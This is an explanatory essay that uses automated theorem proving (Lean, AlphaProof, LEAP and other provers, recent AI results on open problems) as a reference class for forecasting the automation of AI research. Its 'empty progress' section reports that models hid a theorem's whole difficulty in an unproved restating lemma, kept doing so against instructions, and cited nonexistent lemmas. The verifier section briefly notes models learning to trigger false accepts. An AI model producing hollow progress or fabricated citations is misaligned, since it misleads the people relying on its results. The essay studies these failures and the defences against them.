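# Automated theorem proving as a reference class for automating AI research

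## Theorem proving, AI research and the idea of an automatic verifier

Automated theorem proving uses computer programs to find mathematical proofs. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s, and for most of that time working mathematicians could ignore it. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the turning point to July 2025, when several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Sixteen months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns prime numbers and had been open since 1859. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that the formal proof is a code archive of 17 million lines.

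AI companies also want to automate their own research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028. Whether progress in automating mathematics bears on that forecast depends largely on why that progress was so fast. One possible explanation is that computers can check proofs easily and almost without error.

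### Formal proofs and Lean

A proof in a journal is an argument in prose and formulas that leaves readers to fill in the small steps, whereas a formal proof includes every step. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates the definition David Hilbert gave about a century ago: a formal proof is a list of statements A₁, …, Aₙ, ending with the theorem, in which every Aᵢ is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, Aⱼ and the implication Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ. Finding such a list may take centuries, but a program can check it by testing each entry against this rule, which requires no insight.

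Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is a programming language and proof assistant, meaning software in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs that the computer then checks. Its logic is richer than Hilbert's list, but the principle is the same. *The Math Is Haunted* (2025), an introduction for programmers, starts from a theorem that takes two lines:

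```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  rfl
```

The first line gives the theorem's name and, after the colon, its statement. The second line is the proof, which consists of one tactic, an instruction that transforms or closes the current goal. The tactic `rfl`, short for reflexivity, closes any goal whose two sides are identical once Lean has unfolded the definitions. If the statement were 2 = 3, the same second line would produce an error. Longer proofs chain many tactics. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026) compares writing such a proof to playing a game in which the board shows the remaining goals and each move changes them until none is left.

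Tactics can be elaborate programs with bugs of their own, but these bugs don't compromise the result, because every tactic has to produce a proof term, a full proof in Lean's core language, which the proof kernel then checks. The Lean reference manual describes the kernel as a minimal program that only checks proof terms. *What is the kernel?*, a guide for people who want to write their own, calls the idea behind this design the de Bruijn criterion, which means that a reader needs to trust only the small checker, however complicated the search for the proof was. Several independent kernels exist, so a sceptic can check the same proof with more than one.

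This arrangement is close to ideal for AI, because a language model that gets nine proofs in ten wrong is still useful if the proof kernel rejects the nine. The model can also build on Mathlib, Lean's library of checked mathematics, which according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) has over two million lines and covers most of an undergraduate degree. Taylor, a mathematician with little programming experience, had two joint papers in Lean within a month of starting in early 2026, with language models writing the code. This machine translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language is called autoformalization.

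The proof kernel certifies only that a theorem has a valid proof, though. The manual's advice on validating a Lean proof separates this from the question of what the theorem's statement means, which can't be answered mechanically. Lean also doesn't measure whether a theorem was worth proving. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich remarks in Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

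### Verifiers and training

Lean is a verifier, a program that judges a proposed answer without human help. A verifier checks the answer against a specification, a precise statement of what the answer must satisfy, but it can't check whether the specification matches what people intended. Lean's proof kernel is an exact verifier. A test suite that runs a program on a few hundred inputs is an approximate verifier, because the program may still fail on an untested input. A measurement that varies from run to run is a noisy verifier. A wrong answer that passes a verifier is called a false accept.

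Verifiers matter to AI mainly because of a training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), the term comes from Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 made the method popular. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the training loop. The model generates several attempts at a problem, and the verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make passing attempts more likely and failing ones less likely, and the loop repeats with another problem. In the algorithm that DeepSeek-R1 used, the weight of each attempt is its reward minus the average reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two out of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43,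 so each pass gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. No person grades the attempts, so the loop can run as often as the computing budget allows.

### The stages of machine learning research

Research in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, has no single product comparable to a proof. A project runs through six stages: choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing the code, making the code fast, running it, and interpreting the result. Others divide this work differently. Chan and colleagues use four stages, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses seven, and Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks.

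Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model could do its work with less computation by using sparse attention, a design in which the model relates each word to a selection of the other words instead of all of them. Choosing this question over others takes research taste, the skill of picking questions and experiments that turn out to be worthwhile. The researcher then designs the experiment, choosing the model's size, the data and the standard version to compare against, and the new design has to be coded. The first version may well run slower than the standard one, so someone has to write a better GPU kernel, a small program that runs one operation on a graphics processor. During the run, people watch for crashes and instabilities, and on large runs, Chan and colleagues note, they rely on rules of thumb and intervene as they go. If the new model does worse, either the idea is bad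 or the code has a mistake, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

That last difficulty came up in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), for which Owen interviewed eight researchers about their work. One of them asked whether anyone would be willing to conclude that an architecture did not work after an AI agent had reported failure. Another had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, which fits the eight researchers' general view that hypotheses and planning are vital but quick, while coding and debugging are slow. Owen's full report adds that they regarded building a prototype and optimizing an established system as different jobs.

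The slow stages are generally also the ones whose output a program can test. But the hours a stage takes don't measure how much time automating it would save. Once AI has taken over the coding, the pace of a project depends on whatever is left, which may be a stage that used to take an afternoon.

### Mathematics as a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases whose outcomes are used to forecast a new one. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued for using reference classes because people who forecast from the details of their own plan tend to underestimate its cost and duration, and looking at how similar plans turned out corrects for this. The recurring difficulty is choosing the class. For example, the estimated risk that a given aircraft will crash depends on whether it is compared with all aircraft, aircraft of the same model or aircraft flown by the same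 airline.

AI research also belongs to several classes at once. It happens on computers, as mathematics increasingly does, and it is an experimental science, which mathematics mostly is not. Moreover, a class with a single member yields no frequencies. Mathematics can support a forecast about AI research only if whatever made it go fast is present in AI research too, and for that reason the argument needs a premise about causes:

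AI automated mathematics quickly, and one of the main reasons was that results could be checked exactly and with little effort. Much of AI research can also be checked with little effort, so AI will automate AI research quickly too.

The second sentence includes the word "exact", but the third omits it. One crux is whether that omission matters. Another is whether "much" is enough, since the parts of research that nobody can check easily might delay all the others. Epoch AI warns of a related error it calls streetlighting, in which forecasters extrapolate from the tasks that are easiest to measure, though these may not be representative of research.

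### Wei's verifier's law

The best-known general statement of the link between checking and automation is in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, published by the AI researcher Jason Wei in July 2025. Wei starts by observing that many tasks are far easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes a while to solve but a moment to verify. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much effort to check as to do. Some are harder to check than to do. Anybody can invent a diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. Creating an answer key, or a set of tests with good coverage, takes effort once and makes every later check easy.

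The law itself has two parts. The ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei breaks verifiability into five properties:

- objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- fast to check: a check takes seconds;
- scalable to check: many checks can run at the same time;
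- low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely;
- continuous reward: the check can rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

The listed properties matter for training because quick, reliable checks that run in parallel allow many updates to the model, each containing a lot of information.

This law is better treated as a hypothesis with a plausible mechanism. Verifiability has no unit, so "proportional" cannot mean anything exact. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of those are easy to verify. But Wei also observes that benchmarks without the first four properties would have trouble becoming popular, so there are few hard-to-verify tasks to compare with.

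Wei did not apply the list to the three tasks below, and the entries are rough judgements based on how each check works. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage in building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. A pretraining recipe specifies the data, the architecture and the training settings.

| Property | Lean proof | GPU kernel | New pretraining recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
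| Objective truth | Yes, for a given formal statement | Yes: same output as a reference program, in less time | Partly: lower prediction error is better, but people weigh the resulting abilities differently |
| Fast to check | Yes for short proofs, less so for millions of lines | Yes, usually seconds | No: hours for a small trial, weeks or more at full scale |
| Scalable to check | Yes, on ordinary processors | Yes, with enough graphics processors | Barely: every check is a training run |
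| Low noise | Yes | Mostly: tests are finite and timings vary | Partly: small trials can mislead about large runs |
| Continuous reward | No: pass or fail | Yes: running time | Yes: prediction error |

The column for pretraining is the weakest, mostly because experiments take so much time and compute. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that carries small machine learning studies from idea to finished paper and allows each experiment up to an hour. An hour is already hundreds of times longer than Wei's few seconds, and it is only enough for a small experiment. One of Owen's interviewees pointed to training methods that had never worked on small models and now work, so a small trial may reject a good method as well as pass a bad one.

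For the GPU kernel, the weak spot is noise. Correct code must pass all the tests, but code that passes them can still be wrong, as *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that expanded the tests of HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, eightyfold, after which the measured success rates of models fell by up to 28.9%. From their survey of 58 studies, they also conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs, a distinction that Wei's fourth property does not make. Random errors mostly slow learning down, whereas false accepts that a model can learn to trigger may ruin the training.

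Mathematics does not compare favourably on every criterion, because a Lean proof with one missing step fails just as completely as a page of nonsense. If all eight attempts at a theorem fail during training, every reward equals the group average, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that verifiable rewards tend to be less noisy than human judgements, but that successes may be rare, which makes exploration the hard part. Wei notes that averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems gives a continuous number. This average can be used to rank two models, but not two failed proofs of the same theorem.

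Lean does give some help along the way by displaying the goals that remain after each tactic and letting a user split a theorem into lemmas that pass or fail one at a time. Still, finishing nine lemmas out of ten may mean very little if the tenth contains the whole difficulty. By contrast, a GPU kernel that runs 2% faster is measurably 2% better, and an optimizer can build on it. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 olympiad, received only pass or fail from Lean, and its network had to learn to estimate how far an unfinished proof was from completion. If mathematics progressed quickly with a verifier that lacks the fifth property, the five cannot all be necessary, and counting the entries in a column is a poor way to predict how soon AI will automate a task.

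## How AlphaProof and later Lean provers find proofs

AlphaProof treats a Lean proof as a game, following de Moura's comparison, with each list of open goals as a position and each tactic as a move. Google DeepMind built the system on AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess, shogi and Go. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and was published sixteen months after the olympiad. Unlike a chess program, which can practise forever from one starting position, a prover needs a steady supply of new theorems, and people had written too little formal mathematics to provide them.

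### Practice problems from imperfect translations

Google DeepMind therefore fine-tuned its general language model, Gemini, to translate problems from ordinary prose into Lean. This autoformalization started from about a million problems (Google DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024) and produced 80 million formal statements (Nature Asia, 2025), or roughly eighty per problem. That is too many to check by hand, and a good number of them must be wrong.

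Mistranslated problems can still be useful for training, because AlphaProof needs only a problem statement, without a solution, and the proof kernel checks the proof against the formal statement, regardless of the original problem. Suppose the original asks for a proof that a/b + b/a ≥ 2 for all positive a and b, and the translation leaves out the word "positive". The formal statement is now false, since a = 1 and b = −1 give −2, but AlphaProof can practice by proving its negation using those two numbers. In the supplement to their paper, Hubert and colleagues report a "disprove rate" of 50%, so about half of the attempts in the main training run went into refuting statements. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open problems in Lean, can likewise use false conjectures as tasks, because a model can prove the negation.

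Some mistranslated problems are useless for training. If a problem's assumptions contradict each other, for example, every conclusion follows from them in a line or two. A larger worry is that the translated problems might drift away from the kind of mathematics people care about, which a proof kernel can't detect. Mistranslations are also tolerable only during training. At the olympiad, a proof of a mistranslated problem would earn no points, so people translated all six problems by hand.

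### The network and the tree search

AlphaProof's network has three billion parameters, which is small for a language model. It first learned from 300 billion tokens (fragments of words) of code and mathematics, and then from 300,000 examples taken from Mathlib, each pairing a list of goals with the tactic a human author used at that point. Given the current goals, the network produces tactics to try and an estimate of how much work remains.

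The network's estimate of how many tactics remain makes up for the missing partial credit. Each tactic subtracts one point, so a position whose shortest proof takes five more tactics is worth −5. Once a proof is complete, the program can count back from the end and label every position in it. The network learns from these labels to estimate the value of positions from which it has never completed a proof.

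Playing the network's favourite tactic at each step would fail at the first mistake, so AlphaProof builds a search tree. Each round, called a simulation, starts at the theorem and follows tactics already in the tree until it reaches an unexplored position. There the network proposes six tactics and Lean runs them. Tactics that produce an error drop out, and the others lead to new positions, whose estimated values then update the averages further up the tree. To choose between tactics on the way down, AlphaZero's rule, which AlphaProof refines in several ways, takes the tactic a with the highest value of

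Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value found below tactic a, P(a) is the network's initial preference for a, N is the number of visits to the position, N(a) is the number of times the search chose a on those visits, and c is a constant. The second term is large for tactics the search has rarely tried and shrinks each time it chooses them, so the search eventually tries promising tactics it has neglected.

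Unlike a chess move, a Lean tactic can split a problem into several that must all be solved. For example, to prove that n ≤ m implies n + k ≤ m + k for every natural number k, the induction tactic creates two goals, the case k = 0 and the step from k to k + 1. AlphaProof marks such a split with a special node, where every branch has to succeed, whereas at an ordinary node one successful tactic is enough. According to *AlphaProof Paper* (2025), a set of notes on an explanation by one of the developers, the search gives a special node the value of its hardest branch. If the case k = 0 needs one more tactic and the step needs five, the node's value is −5. Averaging the branches would give too high a value to a split into one trivial goal and one impossible goal.

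### Training on proofs and disproofs

When a search succeeds, each position on the successful path becomes a training example, paired with the tactic that worked there. The network learns to propose that tactic sooner and to estimate more accurately how far the proof is from complete, which makes the next search stronger. This is a form of expert iteration, in which a model repeatedly trains on its own attempts that pass the verifier. The Mathlib examples still make up 10% of the training data.

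AlphaProof has 80 million statements to choose from and is far more likely to attempt some than others. In the supplement, statements labelled "interesting", presumably those that AlphaProof proves sometimes but not reliably, have a sampling weight of 1. Undecided statements get 0.1, fully proved ones 0.001, and disproved ones 0. The trivial mistranslations therefore almost disappear from training once AlphaProof has proved them a few times.

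The program sets its search budget in a similar way. Each statement starts with 250 simulations, and each failure raises its budget by 17%, up to a limit of 16,000, which it reaches after 27 failures. Early in training, the program therefore runs few simulations on problems that are far too hard for it.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

The trained network may still fail to solve a hard olympiad problem, however long it searches. For these cases, Hubert and colleagues use test-time reinforcement learning, in which AlphaProof continues training while it works on the problem. A language model writes many variants of the problem. According to course slides by Boulay, Moulin and Chai, these include simplifications, generalizations and related lemmas. AlphaProof then runs its training loop on the variants and the original problem.

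The network learns nothing from the original problem until an attempt succeeds, but some of the variants are easier, and their proofs may contain the trick required to prove the original. This training produces a network specialized in one problem. Nobody has to write solutions to the variants or even know whether they are true, so here too the method depends on the proof kernel.

The supplement shows how much this helps on Google's formal-imo benchmark, a collection of past olympiad problems in Lean. A TPU is Google's AI chip, and a TPU-day is one chip running for a day.

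| Method and computation per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| Tree search, 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

Computation grows 360,000-fold from the top row to the bottom. The success rate in number theory roughly doubles, but four out of five combinatorics problems remain unsolved.

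### The 2024 olympiad, problem by problem

The same pattern appeared at the contest. AlphaProof worked on the five problems outside geometry, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, took the sixth.

| Problem | Task | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, algebra | Find all real α for which ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every n | AlphaProof, 7 points | Up to three days |
| 2, number theory | Find all pairs (a, b) for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is eventually constant | AlphaProof, 7 points | Up to three days |
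| 3, combinatorics | Prove that part of a sequence that counts its own terms eventually repeats | No solution | – |
| 4, geometry | Prove that two angles in a figure add up to 180° | AlphaGeometry 2, 7 points | 19 seconds |
| 5, combinatorics | Find how many attempts a snail needs to cross a grid with hidden monsters | No solution | – |
| 6, algebra | Find how many values f(r) + f(−r) can take for a certain class of functions | AlphaProof, 7 points | Up to three days |

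The total was 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Only five contestants solved problem 6, which concerns functions f on the rational numbers such that, for all x and y, at least one of two equations holds: f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y) (*IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, 2024). Contestants had two sessions of 4.5 hours, so comparing the score with a human medallist's leaves out a large difference in time. Google DeepMind's announcement gives no figure for the computation used for each solution, but the benchmark runs with test-time training used 50 to 500 TPU-days per problem.

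Four of the problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, and a Lean theorem has to contain the answer. A participant in Wieser's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), a Lean forum thread, quotes an explanation that the developers had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model, generate hundreds of candidate answers, and it guessed correctly on all four problems. A wrong candidate produces a false theorem, which AlphaProof can refute as it does a mistranslated practice problem. Despite the correct guess on problem 5, AlphaProof found no proof.

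### Whole proofs and subgoals

AlphaProof's network writes one tactic at a time, and the search does the planning. In 2025 several groups had the language model write an entire Lean proof in one go, which lets it plan in prose before writing the code. A long proof written this way can go wrong in many places, and a single error makes it invalid. One remedy is to split the theorem into subgoals and prove those separately.

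Lean makes this easy with `sorry`, a placeholder that closes a goal for the time being. Here is a proof sketch for a simple inequality:

```
theorem two_mul_le (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a^2 + b^2 := by
  have h : 0 ≤ (a - b)^2 := by sorry
  nlinarith [h]
```

The second line is the claim that (a − b)² is never negative, with its proof left for later. The third derives the theorem from that claim. Lean accepts the sketch with a warning, and this acceptance confirms that the theorem follows once somebody proves the claim.

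DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2025, used such sketches to make training data. A large general model wrote a plan in prose and a matching Lean sketch, and a smaller prover with seven billion parameters tried to fill each gap. When it had filled them all, DeepSeek joined the pieces into a complete proof and combined it with the plan, to connect informal reasoning with formal code. DeepSeek trained the final model on these examples and then on the model's own attempts, rewarding proofs that Lean accepted. The model solved 49 of 658 problems from the Putnam, a difficult North American mathematics competition for undergraduates.

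### AlphaProof Nexus and the Erdős problems

General language models meanwhile improved quickly. At the 2025 olympiad, a version of Gemini scored 35 points, writing its proofs in ordinary prose within the contestants' time limit (Google DeepMind, 2025). If such a model can also write Lean and correct its mistakes, it may not need a specialized prover.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) tested this on open problems with a framework named AlphaProof Nexus. Its basic agent is a simple loop in which Gemini 3.1 Pro edits a Lean file that contains the theorem and a `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean compiles the file after each edit and returns any error messages, which Gemini uses for the next edit. If gaps remain at the end of a session, the agent writes what it has learned into the file as a comment, and a new session starts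 from that file. Several copies of the agent run independently until one completes the proof.

The full-featured agent can also call AlphaProof to fill gaps, and its ten copies share a pool of unfinished sketches. It used AlphaProof this way on Erdős problem 125, which had been open since 1996. Let A be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the same in base 4. The question is whether the sums of a number from A and a number from B make up a positive share of all whole numbers, as measured by lower density. Gemini guessed that they do not and wrote a sketch with several lemmas. AlphaProof proved three of them in ten minutes but failed on the central one. Gemini then split that lemma into two steps, finding powers of 3 and 4 that lie close together and then showing that the sums leave large gaps at those scales. On the next call, AlphaProof proved every remaining goal in under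 three minutes.

The shared pool needs a ranking, and Lean can't say which of two unfinished sketches is better. Tsoukalas and colleagues have a cheaper model compare seven sketches at a time and convert the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. To pick the next sketch to work on, the agent calculates

q + 0.2 · √V / (v + 1)

where q is the rating scaled to lie between 0 and 1, V is the total number of visits to the top 64 sketches and v is the number of visits to this one. After 100 visits in total, the best-rated sketch scores 1.2 if it has had nine of them. The lowest-rated of the 64 scores 2.0 if it has had none, so it goes first. The rule has the same shape as the one in AlphaProof's tree search, but the values come from a language model's opinion instead of a network trained on finished proofs.

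The full-featured agent solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems that volunteers had translated into Lean. Two of the nine were parts of the same problem, which had been open for 56 years. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. Gemini had translated these conjectures into Lean. To guard against mistranslation, the agent first had to prove that each formal definition produced the sequence's known opening terms.

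Tsoukalas and colleagues report a cost of a few hundred dollars per Erdős problem, but this covers only the successful run. The agent needed 353 runs to get nine solutions, or about 39 runs per solution. If failed runs cost the same as successful ones, each solution cost around ten thousand dollars. The true figure is probably higher, because failed runs continued up to a limit of 3,000 sessions. For the OEIS conjectures, *OEIS Open* (2026) reports the developers' estimate of about $10 per solved conjecture.

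After the full-featured agent had solved nine Erdős problems, Tsoukalas and colleagues tested the basic agent on the same nine, and it solved them all. The full-featured agent was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138, but it cost about twice as much as the basic agent on most of the others. Tsoukalas and colleagues had not expected the basic agent to do so well, because simple loops did poorly on competition problems when they planned the study. They attribute the change to both better language models and Lean's feedback.

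The nine problems were the ones the full-featured agent had solved, so the selection should have favoured it, which makes the basic agent's result more impressive. The selection also means that nobody knows how many of the other 344 problems the basic agent would have solved. AlphaProof alone solved none of the nine with about 64 TPU-hours per problem, though it ran without test-time training. The basic agent's simple loop needs a strong model, since it also solved none when smaller Gemini models replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro.

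General models have since done much better. On the same 492 OEIS conjectures, with at most $50 for each, *OEIS Open* found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 26% and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%, compared with 9% for AlphaProof Nexus. A later prover, *h1* (2026), attempted Problem 125 in its developers' comparison with AlphaProof Nexus, but all its attempts hit Lean's time limits.

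### LEAP and the problem of empty progress

Tsoukalas and colleagues also examined the best unfinished sketches on problems that the agent had failed to solve. Often a sketch had moved the entire difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words and was left unproved with `sorry`. The model kept doing this even when told not to. Other sketches relied on lemmas that the model described as known results from the literature but that did not exist. Lean reports no error in either kind of sketch, because the theorem does follow from the unproved lemmas.

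*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by reviewing each proof plan before pursuing it. The system also uses only a general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each goal, the model writes an informal proof, translates it into Lean and revises it in response to error messages. If that fails, it drafts a plan with intermediate lemmas and turns the plan into a sketch in which only the lemmas may contain `sorry`. Lean checks that the lemmas together imply the goal. A separate call to the model then judges whether the lemmas are relevant and easier than the goal. If they are, they become new goals; otherwise, LEAP discards the plan.

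The reviewer mattered on problem A5 of the 2025 Putnam, one of the hardest in the tests. LEAP proved it within two runs. Without the reviewer, eight runs failed, and in one of them the model unfolded a definition and folded it back up, producing a lemma identical to its original goal. This test used a single problem, so it shows that the failure can happen but is weak evidence of how common it is.

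LEAP keeps all goals and plans in one graph. A goal is proved if any one of its plans succeeds, and a plan succeeds if all of its lemmas are proved. AlphaProof's tree works similarly, but with tactics instead of whole lemmas. Different plans in LEAP can share a lemma, so it has to be proved only once. When Kung and colleagues replaced the graph with a tree that does not share lemmas, the success rate on the harder half of their benchmark fell from 56.7% to 40.0%.

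That benchmark, Lean-IMO-Bench, consists of 60 olympiad-style problems. Kung and colleagues describe LEAP's improvement over unaided general models as a rise from under 10% to 70%. The starting point depends on the number of tries. A single try by Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded about 2% of the time on average, but with 128 independent tries per problem, the model solved 7 of the 60, or about 12%. LEAP solved 42 in two runs, each involving many calls to the model. Like AlphaProof, it had uneven results across subjects, solving every algebra and number theory problem but only two of the eight harder combinatorics problems.

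Two smaller experiments help explain the improvement. On the easier half of the benchmark, one attempt with up to 20 rounds of corrections solved 36.6% of the problems, compared with 20.0% for 128 fresh attempts. With the same corrections, the specialized prover Goedel-Prover-V2 fell from 10.0% to 6.6%, so using error messages well seems to be a general skill that training on proofs alone does not provide. In the other experiment, giving Gemini a correct informal proof did not increase how many problems it solved in 128 attempts. Its main difficulty was writing long Lean proofs without a mistake.

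LEAP also proved all nine of the Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus had solved, without using AlphaProof or having access to the earlier proofs. The choice of model matters as well as the design. Numina-Lean-Agent, a more loosely organized coding agent, solved a third of Lean-IMO-Bench with Gemini 3.1 Pro as its main model and 60% with Claude Opus 4.5.

### What Lean does in each design

All these systems use the same verifier, but they get different things from it.

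| System | Reward in training | Filter in search | Source of error messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Yes | Yes, after every tactic | No, failed tactics drop out |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Yes | Yes, for subgoals and whole proofs | No |
| AlphaProof Nexus, basic agent | No | Yes, for edited files | Yes |
| LEAP | No | Yes, for proofs and sketches | Yes |

When Lean supplies the training reward, its checks have to be exact and use little compute, because AlphaProof learns from whatever proofs Lean accepts and needs millions of them to improve. The basic agent leaves Gemini's parameters unchanged, so an isolated mistake by the verifier could spoil one proof but could not train a bad habit into the model. Error messages can be even less exact because they only have to point towards the fault. Ordinary compilers and test suites produce them for any program, including the code of a machine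 learning experiment.

The models that rate proof sketches in AlphaProof Nexus and review plans in LEAP are unreliable, and their mistakes can waste days of computation. But they can't get a wrong proof accepted, because the proof kernel checks the finished proof. An AI system that plans experiments could use similar models to choose between ideas, but if no exact check follows, the models' mistakes end up in the conclusions.

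## How fast mathematics was automated, and how much formal checking contributed

AlphaProof achieved a silver-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024. A year later, general models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold with proofs written in ordinary prose. The results drew mathematicians' attention, but Quanta Magazine points out that olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, so the medals were weak evidence about research.

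### From Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis

The first open problems that AI solved in any number came from Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician who posed hundreds of short questions, many of them obscure. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), answers to his questions were still AI's greatest successes in mathematics in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of the problems, and the number still open was already falling. Quanta counts 111 problems whose status changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, although in some cases an old solution had simply been rediscovered.

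AI's early contribution was modest. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia on 700 open problems from Bloom's list. It solved four without human help, and most of its solutions were quite elementary. One problem listed as open, dating from 1980, was nearly identical to a question in a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. In *AI for mathematics*, Dahlgren (2026) reports that AI had helped solve around 50 Erdős problems by late March 2026.

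Progress sped up that summer. In June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the work of four AI systems on ten research problems, and Johnson, in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, reports that seven of the ten got a passing grade. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* counts two refutations from late July among AI's successes, one of a 30-year-old conjecture about network flows and the other of a 153-year-old conjecture of James Clerk Maxwell. On August 1, OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems. The tokens needed to find all ten would have cost about $2,000 at the company's prices.

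On September 8, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" under a smooth outside force. The question was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had already been making progress on it by following a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had begun. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the controversy that followed.

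Four weeks later OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers solve 63% of the problems in full and special cases of another 27%. OpenAI has since withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes the company as saying that almost every result came from a single agent with a single prompt. The average result took about three hours of computation, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. But the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, or eleven for every problem in the release. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each result cost between $1,000 and $11,000, which is still less than a few months of a mathematician's salary.

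The most surprising paper concerned the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the primes. The Riemann hypothesis places all its nontrivial zeros on the line with real part 1/2. Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin, narrowing region at the edge of where they might lie. OpenAI's model proved in 199 pages that no zero has a real part above 7/8. It follows that the number of primes below x differs from its predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁶, that is a maximum error of about 10¹⁴, whereas the full hypothesis gives about 10⁸. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined a proof of this that did not also prove the full hypothesis.

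The full hypothesis took another six weeks. On November 20 Alpöge posted a four-page note about the proof found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that there was no paper, only Lean code. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed full confidence in the proof, according to *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician's Riemann hypothesis proof* (News Made Clear, 2026).

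### Counting solved problems

Famous examples can exaggerate a trend, so a count over a fixed list is more useful. In August, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) called the rate at which people solve problems from pre-existing lists a crude metric, and found an acceleration in mathematics likely but hard to measure. By December, the acceleration was no longer hard to measure. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together. The best previous year had four, or two per six months, so the rate was about sixteen times that of the best year and far higher than that of a typical one.

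Ranking problems by mentions avoids selecting them for their suitability to AI, but it favours problems with a name and a crisp statement, which AI companies also look for. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026), a mathematician at Ohio State University, describes the new method of research as pasting in an open problem, adding some encouragement and waiting an hour or two. Anderson considers that publishing a list of problems makes a field a target. The count therefore measures how fast AI settles well-posed questions, and mathematics as a whole may have sped up by much less.

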